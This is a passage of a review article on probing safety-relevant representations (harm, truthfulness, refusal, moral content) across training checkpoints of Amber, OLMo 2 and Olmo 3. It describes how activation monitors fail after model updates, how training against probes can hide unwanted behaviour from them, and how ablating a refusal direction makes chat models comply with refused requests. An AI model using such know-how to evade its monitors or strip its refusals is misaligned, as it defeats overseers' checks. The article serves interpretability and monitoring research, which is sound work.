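# Probing safety-relevant representations across the training checkpoints of a language model

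## How a model is probed at successive points in its training

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step, first until the model predicts text well and later until it answers questions as an assistant. This takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The checkpoints of one training run, in order, make up a trajectory.

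Every checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can load it, feed it text and record the numbers it computes before it produces a word. They examine those numbers for properties that bear on safety, such as whether a request is harmful, a statement is true, or the model is about to refuse or is writing in the voice of a harmful character. Repeating the measurements at successive checkpoints can show when the model began to represent a distinction and whether that representation later moved or broke down. The measurements do not explain why a result changed between checkpoints, because the cause could be the stage of training, the data used in that stage, or the way it was measured.

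### Checkpoints, stages and open models

Engineers save checkpoints, or intermediate copies of a model, mainly so that training can resume after a fault. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) also describes research uses, such as restarting a run with different data or reproducing a sudden jump in the training error. Many developers don't release their checkpoints, so research on how models change during training depends on a few families of models whose makers did. The Pythia project set the precedent with 154 checkpoints for models of 70 million to 12 billion weights. Liu and colleagues later released 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model of 6.7 billion weights. They divided its training text of 1.26 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 360 equal chunks, so neighbouring checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart.

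Two newer model families, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Apertus from a Swiss group around EPFL and ETH Zurich, extend the record beyond pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every intermediate checkpoint and the data for each stage. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) released intermediate checkpoints of models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and scripts that rebuild the training data, so that outsiders can audit each step of development.

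Olmo 3 follows the usual order of training stages. Its 7-billion-parameter version began with pretraining on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining followed on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then came a shorter stage with long documents. These stages produce the base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own answers, many of which a program can check.

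Training stages can overlap, and their order and starting checkpoints vary between models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, so the base model has already been trained on text of the kind that SFT uses. In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning comes before DPO, according to Laubrock (2026) in *Represented but misread*. Olmo 3 splits into a "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Instruct starts from a checkpoint that has already had SFT on reasoning examples, rather than from the base model. A comparison between the base model and the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore spans two rounds of SFT. Liu and colleagues built AmberSafe, the DPO version of Amber, from checkpoint 355 rather than the last one.

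### Activations, probes and directions

A model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it computes an activation, a vector of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. In Amber and in the smaller Apertus model the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Both are transformers, the standard design, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running activation, the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack the stream holds only a vector for the token itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer at token *i* as two additions:

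x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Because attention doesn't use later tokens, only activations at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt, so many researchers measure them there.

A linear probe is a simple way to take such a reading. Researchers collect activations for labelled prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and fit one coefficient to each of the activation vector's 4,096 entries so that the weighted sum is high for one class and low for the other. They then test the probe on prompts not used for fitting. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate probe for each of Amber's 32 layers at each of its 360 checkpoints, a total of 11,520 probes for each property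 they studied.

Many studies skip the fitting and subtract one average from another:

r = (1/n₊) Σ x₊ − (1/n₋) Σ x₋

Here x₊ runs over the activations of the n₊ harmful prompts and x₋ over those of the n₋ harmless ones. The result r is a direction in activation space, and the dot product r·x gives each new prompt a score. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate r at every layer and at every token of the chat template that follows the instruction (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's). They kept the candidate with the most effect on refusal and the least on everything else.

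To measure that effect they used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text:

x ← x + αr

The number α sets the strength. With α = 1, chat models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. When Arditi and colleagues instead removed every activation's component along r, the models complied with requests they had refused. The pattern held in 13 open chat models.

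Steering matters because a probe by itself shows only that a distinction is readable. Laubrock asked several base models whether negated statements were true, for example that a certain city is not in China. Probes recovered the truth at or near the maximum score in every model, yet several models answered badly, failing to use information they contained. A probe can also succeed by picking up differences in wording. In Laubrock's other task, telling human from machine-written German texts, classifiers given only word counts separated the classes well too. If harmful prompts contain "bomb" and harmless ones contain "recipe", a good score is little evidence that the model has a concept of harm.

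The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no decision threshold because it depends only on how the examples are ranked. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a monitor that sounds an alarm above a fixed score raises more false alarms. Varshney (2026) simulated such a shift in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. AUROC did not change, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance.

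Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Refit, frozen and mapped probes

A researcher can use one set of labelled prompts to train a new probe, called a refit probe, on each of two checkpoints. A high score means that the information is present in a linearly readable form. The score doesn't show where in the space the information lies, because each new probe can find its own direction. Refit probes also saturate, meaning that their scores reach a ceiling early and can't reflect later change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that accuracy was near 95% by step 4,000 of a 36,000-step stretch of OLMo 2 pretraining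 and stayed flat afterwards.

To use a frozen probe, the researcher trains it on one checkpoint and applies it unchanged to the others. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), the two models must share an architecture, so that layer 12 in one corresponds to layer 12 in the other, and the test prompts must be identical. If the frozen probe keeps its score, the old direction still separates the classes. A lower score is more ambiguous, because the information may have vanished or moved to another direction. The problem is worse when developers train a model to lower a probe's score, because a frozen probe's score can then drop while the unwanted behaviour continues (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, 2026).

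Running refit and frozen probes side by side resolves much of this. Duan did this with fine-tuned models, on which frozen probes often do worse, and found that refitting recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Before applying a probe from one checkpoint to another, Laubrock rescales each checkpoint's activations by their own averages and spreads. This removes overall shifts and changes of scale, so the transfer tests only direction. Laubrock also runs the transfer both ways, from base to final model and back, and averages the losses.

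For the mapped comparison, the researcher feeds the same unlabelled prompts to both checkpoints and fits a realignment map, a matrix that brings the new checkpoint's activations as close as possible to the old one's. The researcher then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses two kinds of map. A ridge map can stretch, shear and shift the space, with a penalty on large matrix entries. A Procrustes map can only re-centre, rotate or reflect it. If a Procrustes map restores the old score, a change of orientation is enough to explain the loss. Refitting the probe requires new labels, which the maps do not, so the paper treats a refit probe as the upper bound on what a repair could achieve.

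To check that a map's success doesn't come from its flexibility alone, Duan fitted maps to shuffled pairs of activations and tried random rotations, and both made the scores worse. A failed map is less informative than a successful one, because the true relation between the checkpoints may not be linear. A close overall fit also doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer well. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that when probes were moved among six models from four families, better alignment of the activation spaces did not mean better transfer. A plausible reason is that a map's fit depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, and a safety-relevant direction need not be among them. The problem may be milder between checkpoints of a single run, which are much more closely related than models from different developers.

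### A rotation in numbers

Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are 2 apart. A probe that projects activations onto the line between the centres produces two overlapping bell curves of scores, with means 2 standard deviations apart. When the means are d′ standard deviations apart, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 2, AUROC is Φ(1.41), about 0.92. Laubrock uses the inverse of this formula to convert AUROC back into a separation.

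If further training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else, refitting the probe recovers the new line. A frozen probe still measures along the old line, where the centres are only 2·cos θ apart.

| Rotation | Cosine with old direction | AUROC, refit probe | AUROC, frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
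| 90° | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At 90 degrees the frozen probe performs at chance, although the model separates the classes just as well as before. Beyond 90 degrees the probe ranks the prompts backwards. A perfect realignment map would undo the rotation and give 0.92 in every row.

The frozen probe would also score 0.76 if there had been no rotation and the centres had instead moved from 2 apart to 1 apart. Refitting the probe distinguishes the two cases, because the refit probe would still score 0.92 after the rotation but only 0.76 after the centres moved closer.

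AUROC saturates in the same setting. Moving the centres from 4 apart to 6 apart raises it from 0.998 to 0.99999, a difference too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. Strong separation also keeps the frozen probe's score high when the direction rotates. With centres 6 apart, the probe still scores 0.98 after a rotation of 60 degrees, so a stable score is weak evidence that the direction has not changed.

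This is a reason to look at the cosine directly and compare it with what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is about six times that size, far larger than chance would usually produce, so it suggests that the new direction is related to the old one. But a frozen probe with that cosine would score only 0.56 in the example, which is too low to treat the two directions as interchangeable.

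The figure of 0.016 also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations vary more in some directions than in others. Some of the random control directions in Laubrock's steering tests came only from the 20 dimensions in which activations varied most. The cosine between two random directions in a 20-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of 0.22. A cosine of 0.2 between two safety directions could therefore be well above chance or typical of chance, depending on how much of the space the model uses.

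The example treated the line between the centres as known, but researchers estimate it from a limited number of prompts, so the expected cosine between two estimates is below 1 even when the direction has not changed. Varshney gives the expected cosine between estimates from two halves of the data as 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d. The number of prompts per class is n, the number of dimensions is d, and ρ is the distance between the class means in units of the noise in one dimension. In the example, with ρ = 2, d = 4,096 and 1,024 prompts per class, κ is 1 and the expected cosine is 0.20. Real classes can lie much farther apart. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, Varshney measured ρ between 33 and 61, which with 256 prompts per class gives an expected cosine between 0.978 and 0.994.

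This matters most early in training, when the classes are barely separate and ρ is small. Low cosines between the directions at neighbouring early checkpoints may be due only to sampling noise, and a later rise may come from the classes moving further apart rather than from the direction stabilising.

### What else changes between two checkpoints

Comparisons between checkpoints within one stage have relatively few confounding factors. Liu and colleagues shuffled all of Amber's text before dividing it into chunks, so each chunk has roughly the same mix, and a change in a probe's results late in training is unlikely to come from a new kind of data. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, still falls tenfold over the run.

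Nearly everything changes at once between training stages, which is called stage–data confounding. From a base model to its SFT checkpoint, the data change from documents to conversations, and the objective changes from predicting text of every kind to imitating responses. The learning rate also changes. Amber's pretraining, for example, ended at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and its chat version used 2 × 10⁻⁵. So do other settings, such as weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists OLMo 2 1B's weight decay as 0.1 in midtraining and none in SFT. Researchers also often give the chat model its template and the base model plain text, so part of the difference may come from the template's markers. Laubrock avoids this by giving both checkpoints the same plain prompt. The other factors can't be separated within a single run, because it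 goes from base model to SFT only once, with one dataset and one set of settings. To find which factor caused a change, researchers have to train more models, varying one factor and holding the rest fixed.

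## Trustworthiness and moral content in early pretraining: Amber and OLMo 2

In 2024 Qian and colleagues probed all 360 Amber checkpoints for properties related to trustworthiness. The probes became accurate early in training, and their accuracy changed little afterwards. Two years later Reblitz-Richardson found the same pattern in OLMo 2 and argued that accuracy is therefore a poor measure for studying most of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson proposed measuring how much noise a probe can withstand instead. This measure kept changing after accuracy levelled off, but mostly because the size of the model's activations changed.

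### Five properties in Amber

Qian and colleagues studied reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness, with one dataset for each. For reliability, they paired questions from TruthfulQA, an 817-question benchmark, with correct and incorrect answers. For toxicity, they used ToxiGen, a collection of benign and implicitly hostile statements about 13 minority groups. The privacy data came partly from an existing benchmark and partly from GPT-4, which wrote new cases and then judged whether they violated anyone's privacy. The fairness probe had to distinguish stereotypes from other statements, and the robustness probe had to distinguish film-review sentences from copies in which random letters had changed case.

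These labels limit what a good score can mean. A successful robustness probe has detected odd capitalisation, but the model may still behave unreliably when its input contains errors. A successful privacy probe may have learned something about how GPT-4 writes about violations.

Qian and colleagues trained the probes on the activation at the last token of each sentence, using 80% of the sentences for training and the rest for testing. The classes were balanced, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. For all five properties, accuracy rose over the early checkpoints and then fluctuated for the rest of pretraining. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, around the 12th to the 18th of 32. The first 60 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, showed the same pattern. Because new probes were fitted at each checkpoint, the directions could still have changed after accuracy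 stopped rising.

When Liu and colleagues ran TruthfulQA as an ordinary benchmark on the same 360 checkpoints, Amber's score appeared to fall during training even though the probes improved. The two results are compatible because a model can fail to use information that a probe finds in it, as Laubrock's base models did. TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions, so a model that gets better at predicting web text may also become more likely to repeat them.

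Qian and colleagues tried to close this gap without retraining the checkpoints. They measured how the next-token predictions of AmberChat, the SFT version of Amber, differed from those of the last pretraining checkpoint, and added that difference to the predictions of earlier checkpoints. TruthfulQA scores improved by varying amounts, and some adjusted checkpoints scored higher than AmberChat itself. This fits the idea that the earlier checkpoints held information they were not using. But AmberChat had also learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain may come from handling the question format better.

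### Steering AmberChat with a halfway checkpoint

For a more direct test, Qian and colleagues steered AmberChat with the mean-difference direction from false to true statements, computed at checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining. They computed the vector on one half of TruthfulQA and tested the steered model on the other half. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers, one for truth and one for informativeness. The second grade is necessary because a model could avoid false answers by always declining to answer.

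| AmberChat | Truth × informativeness | MMLU (general knowledge) | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.373 | 0.366 | 9.2% |
| Steered with checkpoint 179's vector | 0.684 | 0.336 | 3.6% |
| Steered with its own vector | 0.662 | 0.339 | 3.2% |
| Fully fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.406 | 0.236 | 0.2% |

Steering improved truthfulness far more than fine-tuning on the same small dataset. Fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy to about the level of random guessing among four options. Steering also lowered MMLU accuracy, by three points, and it reduced accuracy at recognising stereotypes from 0.538 to 0.500 and accuracy on the sentences with altered capitals from 0.576 to 0.523.

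The second row matters most for a study of trajectories. AmberChat went through about 630 billion more tokens of pretraining and a round of SFT after checkpoint 179, yet the vector from that checkpoint still worked. At least part of the direction that affects truthful answering must have survived this training. The vector's small advantage over AmberChat's own is weak evidence that pretraining vectors are better, since it comes from a single checkpoint and a coarse search over layers and strengths. Qian and colleagues compared steering against fine-tuning, not against random vectors of the same length, so the result also doesn't establish how much of the gain depends on the exact direction.

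They limited the steering strength by monitoring perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. AmberChat's perplexity was 4.5 without steering, and when it rose above about 6, the model's answers degenerated into repeated phrases. In a second test, steering with a vector from OLMo 7B's checkpoint 279 raised the truth-times-informativeness score of that model's SFT version from 0.458 to 0.646.

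Qian and colleagues also sampled checkpoints from across pretraining and found that those with more accurate probes tended to yield better steering vectors. This does not show that probe accuracy is a good guide to steering in general, because almost everything about a language model improves early in training. Two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

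### Fitting and compression

A curve that rises early and then fluctuates does not show what happens during the rest of the run, so Qian and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. At each layer, they tracked I(T, X), the mutual information between the layer's activations T and the first layer's activations X, which stand in for the input. They also tracked I(T, Y), the mutual information between T and the label Y, for example true or false.

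The information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to neural networks in 2015, predicts that these quantities change in two phases. In the fitting phase, the network gains information about both the input and the label. In the compression phase that follows, it discards input information that doesn't help predict the label.

Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute called HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

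HSIC(T, X) = tr(K_T H K_X H) / (n − 1)²

K_T is a table of similarities between every pair of the n sentences at layer T, and K_X is the corresponding table at the first layer. The similarity of two activations t and t′ is exp(−‖t − t′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal. The value is high when sentences that are similar at one layer are also similar at the other.

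I(T, X) only fell across Amber's released checkpoints, which therefore showed no fitting phase. Qian and colleagues suspected that they had missed it, so they retrained from random weights on the first chunk of data, saved checkpoints more often, and found an initial rise in I(T, X). I(T, Y) increased throughout, with some fluctuation for toxicity. If the two phases are real, fitting ended within roughly the first 1/360 of pretraining and compression took up the rest.

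The early rise is not strong support for the theory, because nearly any account of learning would predict an increase from near zero. The rise and later fall in I(T, X) could also be an artifact of the estimator, because HSIC with a fixed σ depends on how large the activations are. HSIC is low when they are very small, because every pair of sentences looks alike, and also when they are very large, because no pair does. Steady growth in activation size could therefore produce both the rise and the fall without any change in what the activations encode, though it would not so easily explain why I(T, Y) kept rising.

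Better evidence for the two phases comes from *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026). Their estimator first rescales every activation to length one to remove the effect of magnitude. They applied it to OLMo 2 checkpoints run on 10,000 samples of web text, with neighbouring tokens as the input and output labels. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about the text to come, then slowly lost information about the text before it. The second phase began at about the time the prediction error started to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

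So the two phases may be a general feature of pretraining in larger models. But Conklin and colleagues measured information about neighbouring words, so their result does not show that information about truth or toxicity also goes through phases. They also cite earlier work on smaller networks in which compression depended on the type of nonlinearity and was not needed for good generalisation.

### When moral content becomes readable in OLMo 2

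The Allen Institute released 37 checkpoints from the start of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, one for every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson used them to follow the early rise in more detail than Amber's more widely spaced checkpoints allow. The main dataset has 240 sentence pairs, each with a moral and a neutral sentence matched for length, structure and topic. The pairs cover the six categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The pairs came from a pool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote based on hand-written examples.

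Three other datasets provide comparisons. The sentiment pairs differ in one adjective, as "delicious soup" and "revolting soup" do. The syntax pairs differ in whether the sentence is well formed. The compositional moral pairs use the same morally loaded verb in both sentences, and the context decides which sentence is better. One pair contrasts "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" with the same sentence containing "humiliate" instead of "protect". In another, a man gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one.

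Reblitz-Richardson averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens, fitted a probe at each of the 16 layers, and defined onset as the first checkpoint where mean accuracy across layers reached 0.70.

| Dataset | Difference within a pair | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | one loaded word, such as "betrayed" for "greeted" | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
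| Sentiment | one adjective | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | context around the same verb | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | well-formedness | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The order of onsets in the third column exactly matches the order of accuracies in the last column, with higher accuracy going with earlier onset. Those accuracies come from a classifier that has no access to the language model and receives only the words in each sentence, with rarer words weighted more heavily. This suggests a simpler explanation than a developmental sequence in which the model learns moral vocabulary, then sentiment, then moral judgment in context, then grammar. With four datasets, an exact match would happen by chance once in 24 times, so it isn't conclusive, but a simple mechanism would explain it. Even an untrained model gives each word its own random vector, and the average of those vectors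 retains traces of which words were present. The moral-word probe already scored 0.59 at step 0. Early training then only has to bring together the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts for a probe to separate sentences that differ in one telling word.

The 0.70 threshold adds to the effect. Accuracy on the compositional and syntax pairs levels off at 0.77, so those curves are already close to their ceiling when they count as having begun. The order of the last two rows is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional experiment with four random splits of the data and got onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The two later onsets come after the syntax onset, which was measured on one split.

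The shared ceiling of 0.77 may arise because a model of this size encodes both properties imperfectly, or because averaging over tokens removes the word-order information that the probe needs. Repeating the test on larger models would help distinguish these explanations, since the ceiling should rise with model size if the model is the cause.

Splitting the moral-word data by category does not give a useful order of emergence either. At the best layer, all six categories reached perfect accuracy by step 3,000. Authority was first, at step 1,000, but each test contained only 16 sentences, and authority's lead over care at that step was two sentences.

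There is little doubt that pretraining alone makes moral categories readable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all five categories it tested were linearly separable in seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. However, the criterion for separability was lenient and included an AUROC threshold of only 0.55.

### Testing on a construction the probe has not seen

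Onset can't distinguish moral content from vocabulary, so Reblitz-Richardson bases the argument for compositional encoding on a different test. The 200 compositional pairs fall into four constructions of 50 pairs each, in which the two sentences differ in the motive for an action, its target, its consequence, or how roles and context combine. In one pair from the last group, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner in one sentence and a guilty prisoner in the other. Reblitz-Richardson trains the probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth.

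At the final checkpoint, the probe's accuracy on the unseen construction averaged 0.848, close to its 0.858 on new pairs of familiar kinds. A classifier using only word counts, trained and tested the same way, scored 0.598. On the role-reversal pairs, where word counts were least informative, the transferred probe still scored 0.81.

This is stronger evidence than an onset date, which could reflect a probe that had only learned that a word like "humiliate" marks the bad sentence. That would help little when the choice is between an innocent and a guilty prisoner. Some word cues do carry over, since "protect" marks the better sentence in both a motive pair and a role-reversal pair. But the word-count classifier could use the same overlap and gained little from it.

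A probe could still transfer by reading the general connotation of single words, without combining them. Word counts treat "hurt" and "guilty" as unrelated, but a language model represents words by how people use them, so it may represent both as unpleasant. Some pairs count against this explanation, since "wealthy" marks the less moral gift but is hardly an unpleasant word. Moral content was also most readable in the middle layers, where the model has had a chance to combine words. A stronger baseline would average fixed word vectors, which carry connotation but no context, and test whether they transfer equally well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against memorised words than for moral judgment in context.

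When the transfer test was repeated at all 37 checkpoints, accuracy began at 0.55 and passed 0.70 by step 3,000, two thousand steps earlier than the onset table shows for the same dataset. It reached 0.78 at step 5,000 and levelled off near 0.82 around step 9,000, so it too was flat for the last three quarters of the series.

### Critical noise

To see past the plateau, Reblitz-Richardson asked how much random noise it takes to make a probe fail. The probe trains on clean activations. Gaussian noise then goes into the test activations at seven increasing strengths, from 0.1 to 100, with ten random draws at each. Critical noise is the lowest strength at which average accuracy drops below 0.6:

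σ* = min { σ : mean accuracy on x + ε < 0.6 }, with each entry of ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

A layer that never drops below 0.6 counts as 100, and the reported figure is the mean over layers. A low figure means the representation is fragile.

Two probes with perfect accuracy can have very different critical noise. Suppose every test activation lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary at distance m. Noise shifts this distance by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so accuracy becomes Φ(m/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 0.6 when σ is about four times m. Critical noise therefore tracks the margin between the classes, which can keep changing long after the probe classifies every test sentence correctly.

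On the moral-word pairs, critical noise and accuracy did part ways:

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 4.7 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that the model's moral representations became about four times more fragile while accuracy did not change. Fragility also varied with depth at step 36,000, where the late layers tolerated noise of 10 and the early layers only 1.4.

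The formula makes σ* depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles in length and nothing else changes, m and σ* both double, although the classes are no easier to tell apart relative to the spread of the data. In OLMo 2 1B, the typical size (root mean square) of an activation's entries grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs the early layers much more than the late ones.

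As a control, Reblitz-Richardson divided the activations at each layer of each checkpoint by their root mean square, fitted a new probe, and applied the noise on the new scale. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, normalised critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0, whereas the raw measure had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7. The ratio between late and early layers, which had been as high as 14.7 in raw units, stayed near 2. The remaining difference between layers may not reflect robustness either, because the normalisation equalises the overall size of the activations but not the shape of their distribution.

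The raw decline had passed a stricter test on the compositional pairs. Reblitz-Richardson set a criterion for a real decline in advance and ran four random splits. Critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, well beyond the variation between splits. After normalisation the decline disappeared here too, and the measure went from 4.1 to 5.9 over the period after saturation. The raw decline was repeatable across splits, but all of them shared the same confound.

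### What remains of the claim about hidden change

The original claim was that fragility still reveals changes in a representation after accuracy stops doing so. In the pretraining run behind that claim, most of the change was in the scale of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and recommends the normalised measure for comparisons between layers, but still treats raw critical noise as safe for comparing checkpoints at one layer. That exception is hard to defend, because the scale of activations can change during training as well as between layers, and the flat normalised curve implies that it changed during this run.

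Raw critical noise is still useful for a narrower purpose, measuring the absolute disturbance that a probe can tolerate. This matters to someone who plans to add noise or a steering vector of fixed size. It is also somewhat useful for comparing models at the same stage of training. After fine-tuning on three matched corpora, probes with nearly equal accuracy differed in critical noise, and about a third of the difference remained after correcting for scale.

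The same confound appeared when Reblitz-Richardson compared architectures. *Output Dilution* (2026) extends the noise test to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of the many small networks in each layer. OLMoE's moral representations looked more fragile than OLMo 2's. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a later study of the six moral categories, found that OLMo 2 tolerated about 2.3 times as much raw noise as OLMoE, but only 1.2 times as much after normalisation. The corrected ratio is uncertain because OLMo 2's critical noise on the normalised test was 10, the strongest noise applied. Critical noise, like accuracy, can saturate when the range of noise is too short, so OLMo 2's true tolerance may be higher.

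In the later study, Reblitz-Richardson also used a measure that doesn't depend on scale. He fitted one probe for each moral category at the same 37 checkpoints, took each probe's coefficients as a direction, and computed the average cosine between the six directions. The average rose from 0.06 at step 0 to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000. It then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. This decline would mean that the model continued to separate the categories slightly, even after all of them had become readable.

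Sampling noise may explain part of the early rise, since each direction comes from only 32 pairs of sentences in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The later decline is harder to explain this way because it runs in the opposite direction, but it is only 0.05. An earlier version of the analysis, which did not fix the probes' random starting points, produced false jumps between 0.28 and 0.38, twice the size of the decline. Repeating the whole series with several fixed seeds would show whether the decline depends on the choice of seed.

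What the six directions share is also uncertain. In the finished model their average cosine was 0.26, against 0.013 for six non-moral properties, such as tense and number, that Reblitz-Richardson tested the same way. So comparing marked sentences with neutral ones doesn't by itself produce the overlap. The overlap could still come from emotional charge, because sentences about betrayal or cruelty are more emotionally charged than their neutral partners. Testing this would require pairs that differ in emotional charge but have no moral content.

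Probes, noise tests and cosines describe the activations but don't measure their effect on the model's output. In one exploratory experiment, Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure this effect by intervening on the activations of OLMo 3 7B at three checkpoints. The average effect was 0.01 at step 0, 7.84 at step 705,000 and 7.95 at the end of the main pretraining stage. Almost all the growth therefore came in the first half of that stage, but the experiment tested no checkpoint between step 0 and step 705,000, so it can't show whether the growth came before or after the probes reached their ceiling.

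## Harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3

The OLMo 2 results cover only the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (June 2026) followed a set of directions through the whole training of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished Instruct model. Even before training, when the model could not have learned anything about harm, their probe did well at separating harmful from harmless requests. They devote much of the study to finding the cause of this false signal, and that cause affects how to interpret the rest of their results.

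### Seven kinds of harm, one layer

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset that sorts harmful requests by type. Pace and colleagues used its seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for training assistants. To find each category's direction at each checkpoint, they averaged the activations of 1,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 1,000 harmless ones. They computed an eighth direction, for general harm, from an equal mix of the seven categories. They used up to 150 other prompts per category for testing.

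All activations came from layer 15 of 32. Pace and colleagues computed the general direction at every layer of the Instruct model, found the highest AUROC at layer 15, and used that layer for every checkpoint. Using one layer makes the checkpoints comparable, but this one was chosen to suit the end of the trajectory. If an earlier checkpoint separated the classes best at layer 10, the study would miss it, and harmfulness could seem to emerge later than it did. Layer 15 is probably a reasonable choice, since Amber's probes were most accurate at layers 12 to 18 of 32. Repeating the analysis at other layers would show how much the results depend on this choice.

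The 39 checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The stage lengths below follow from the token counts and batch sizes that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 7B.

| Stage | Checkpoints used | Length of stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | every 1,000 steps to 9,000, every 10,000 to 90,000, every 100,000 to 900,000 | about 1,414,000 steps |
| Midtraining | steps 1,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 | about 47,700 steps |
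| Long documents | steps 1,000 and 10,000 | about 11,900 steps |
| Finished models | base, SFT, DPO, Instruct | |

Step 900,000 is 64% of the way through pretraining. The next checkpoint in the series comes after another 2.2 trillion tokens and the start of midtraining, when the learning rate jumps about sevenfold. Pace and colleagues call step 100,000 "mid pretraining", but by then the model has been trained on only about 7% of its pretraining text.

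### Why an untrained model seems to detect harm

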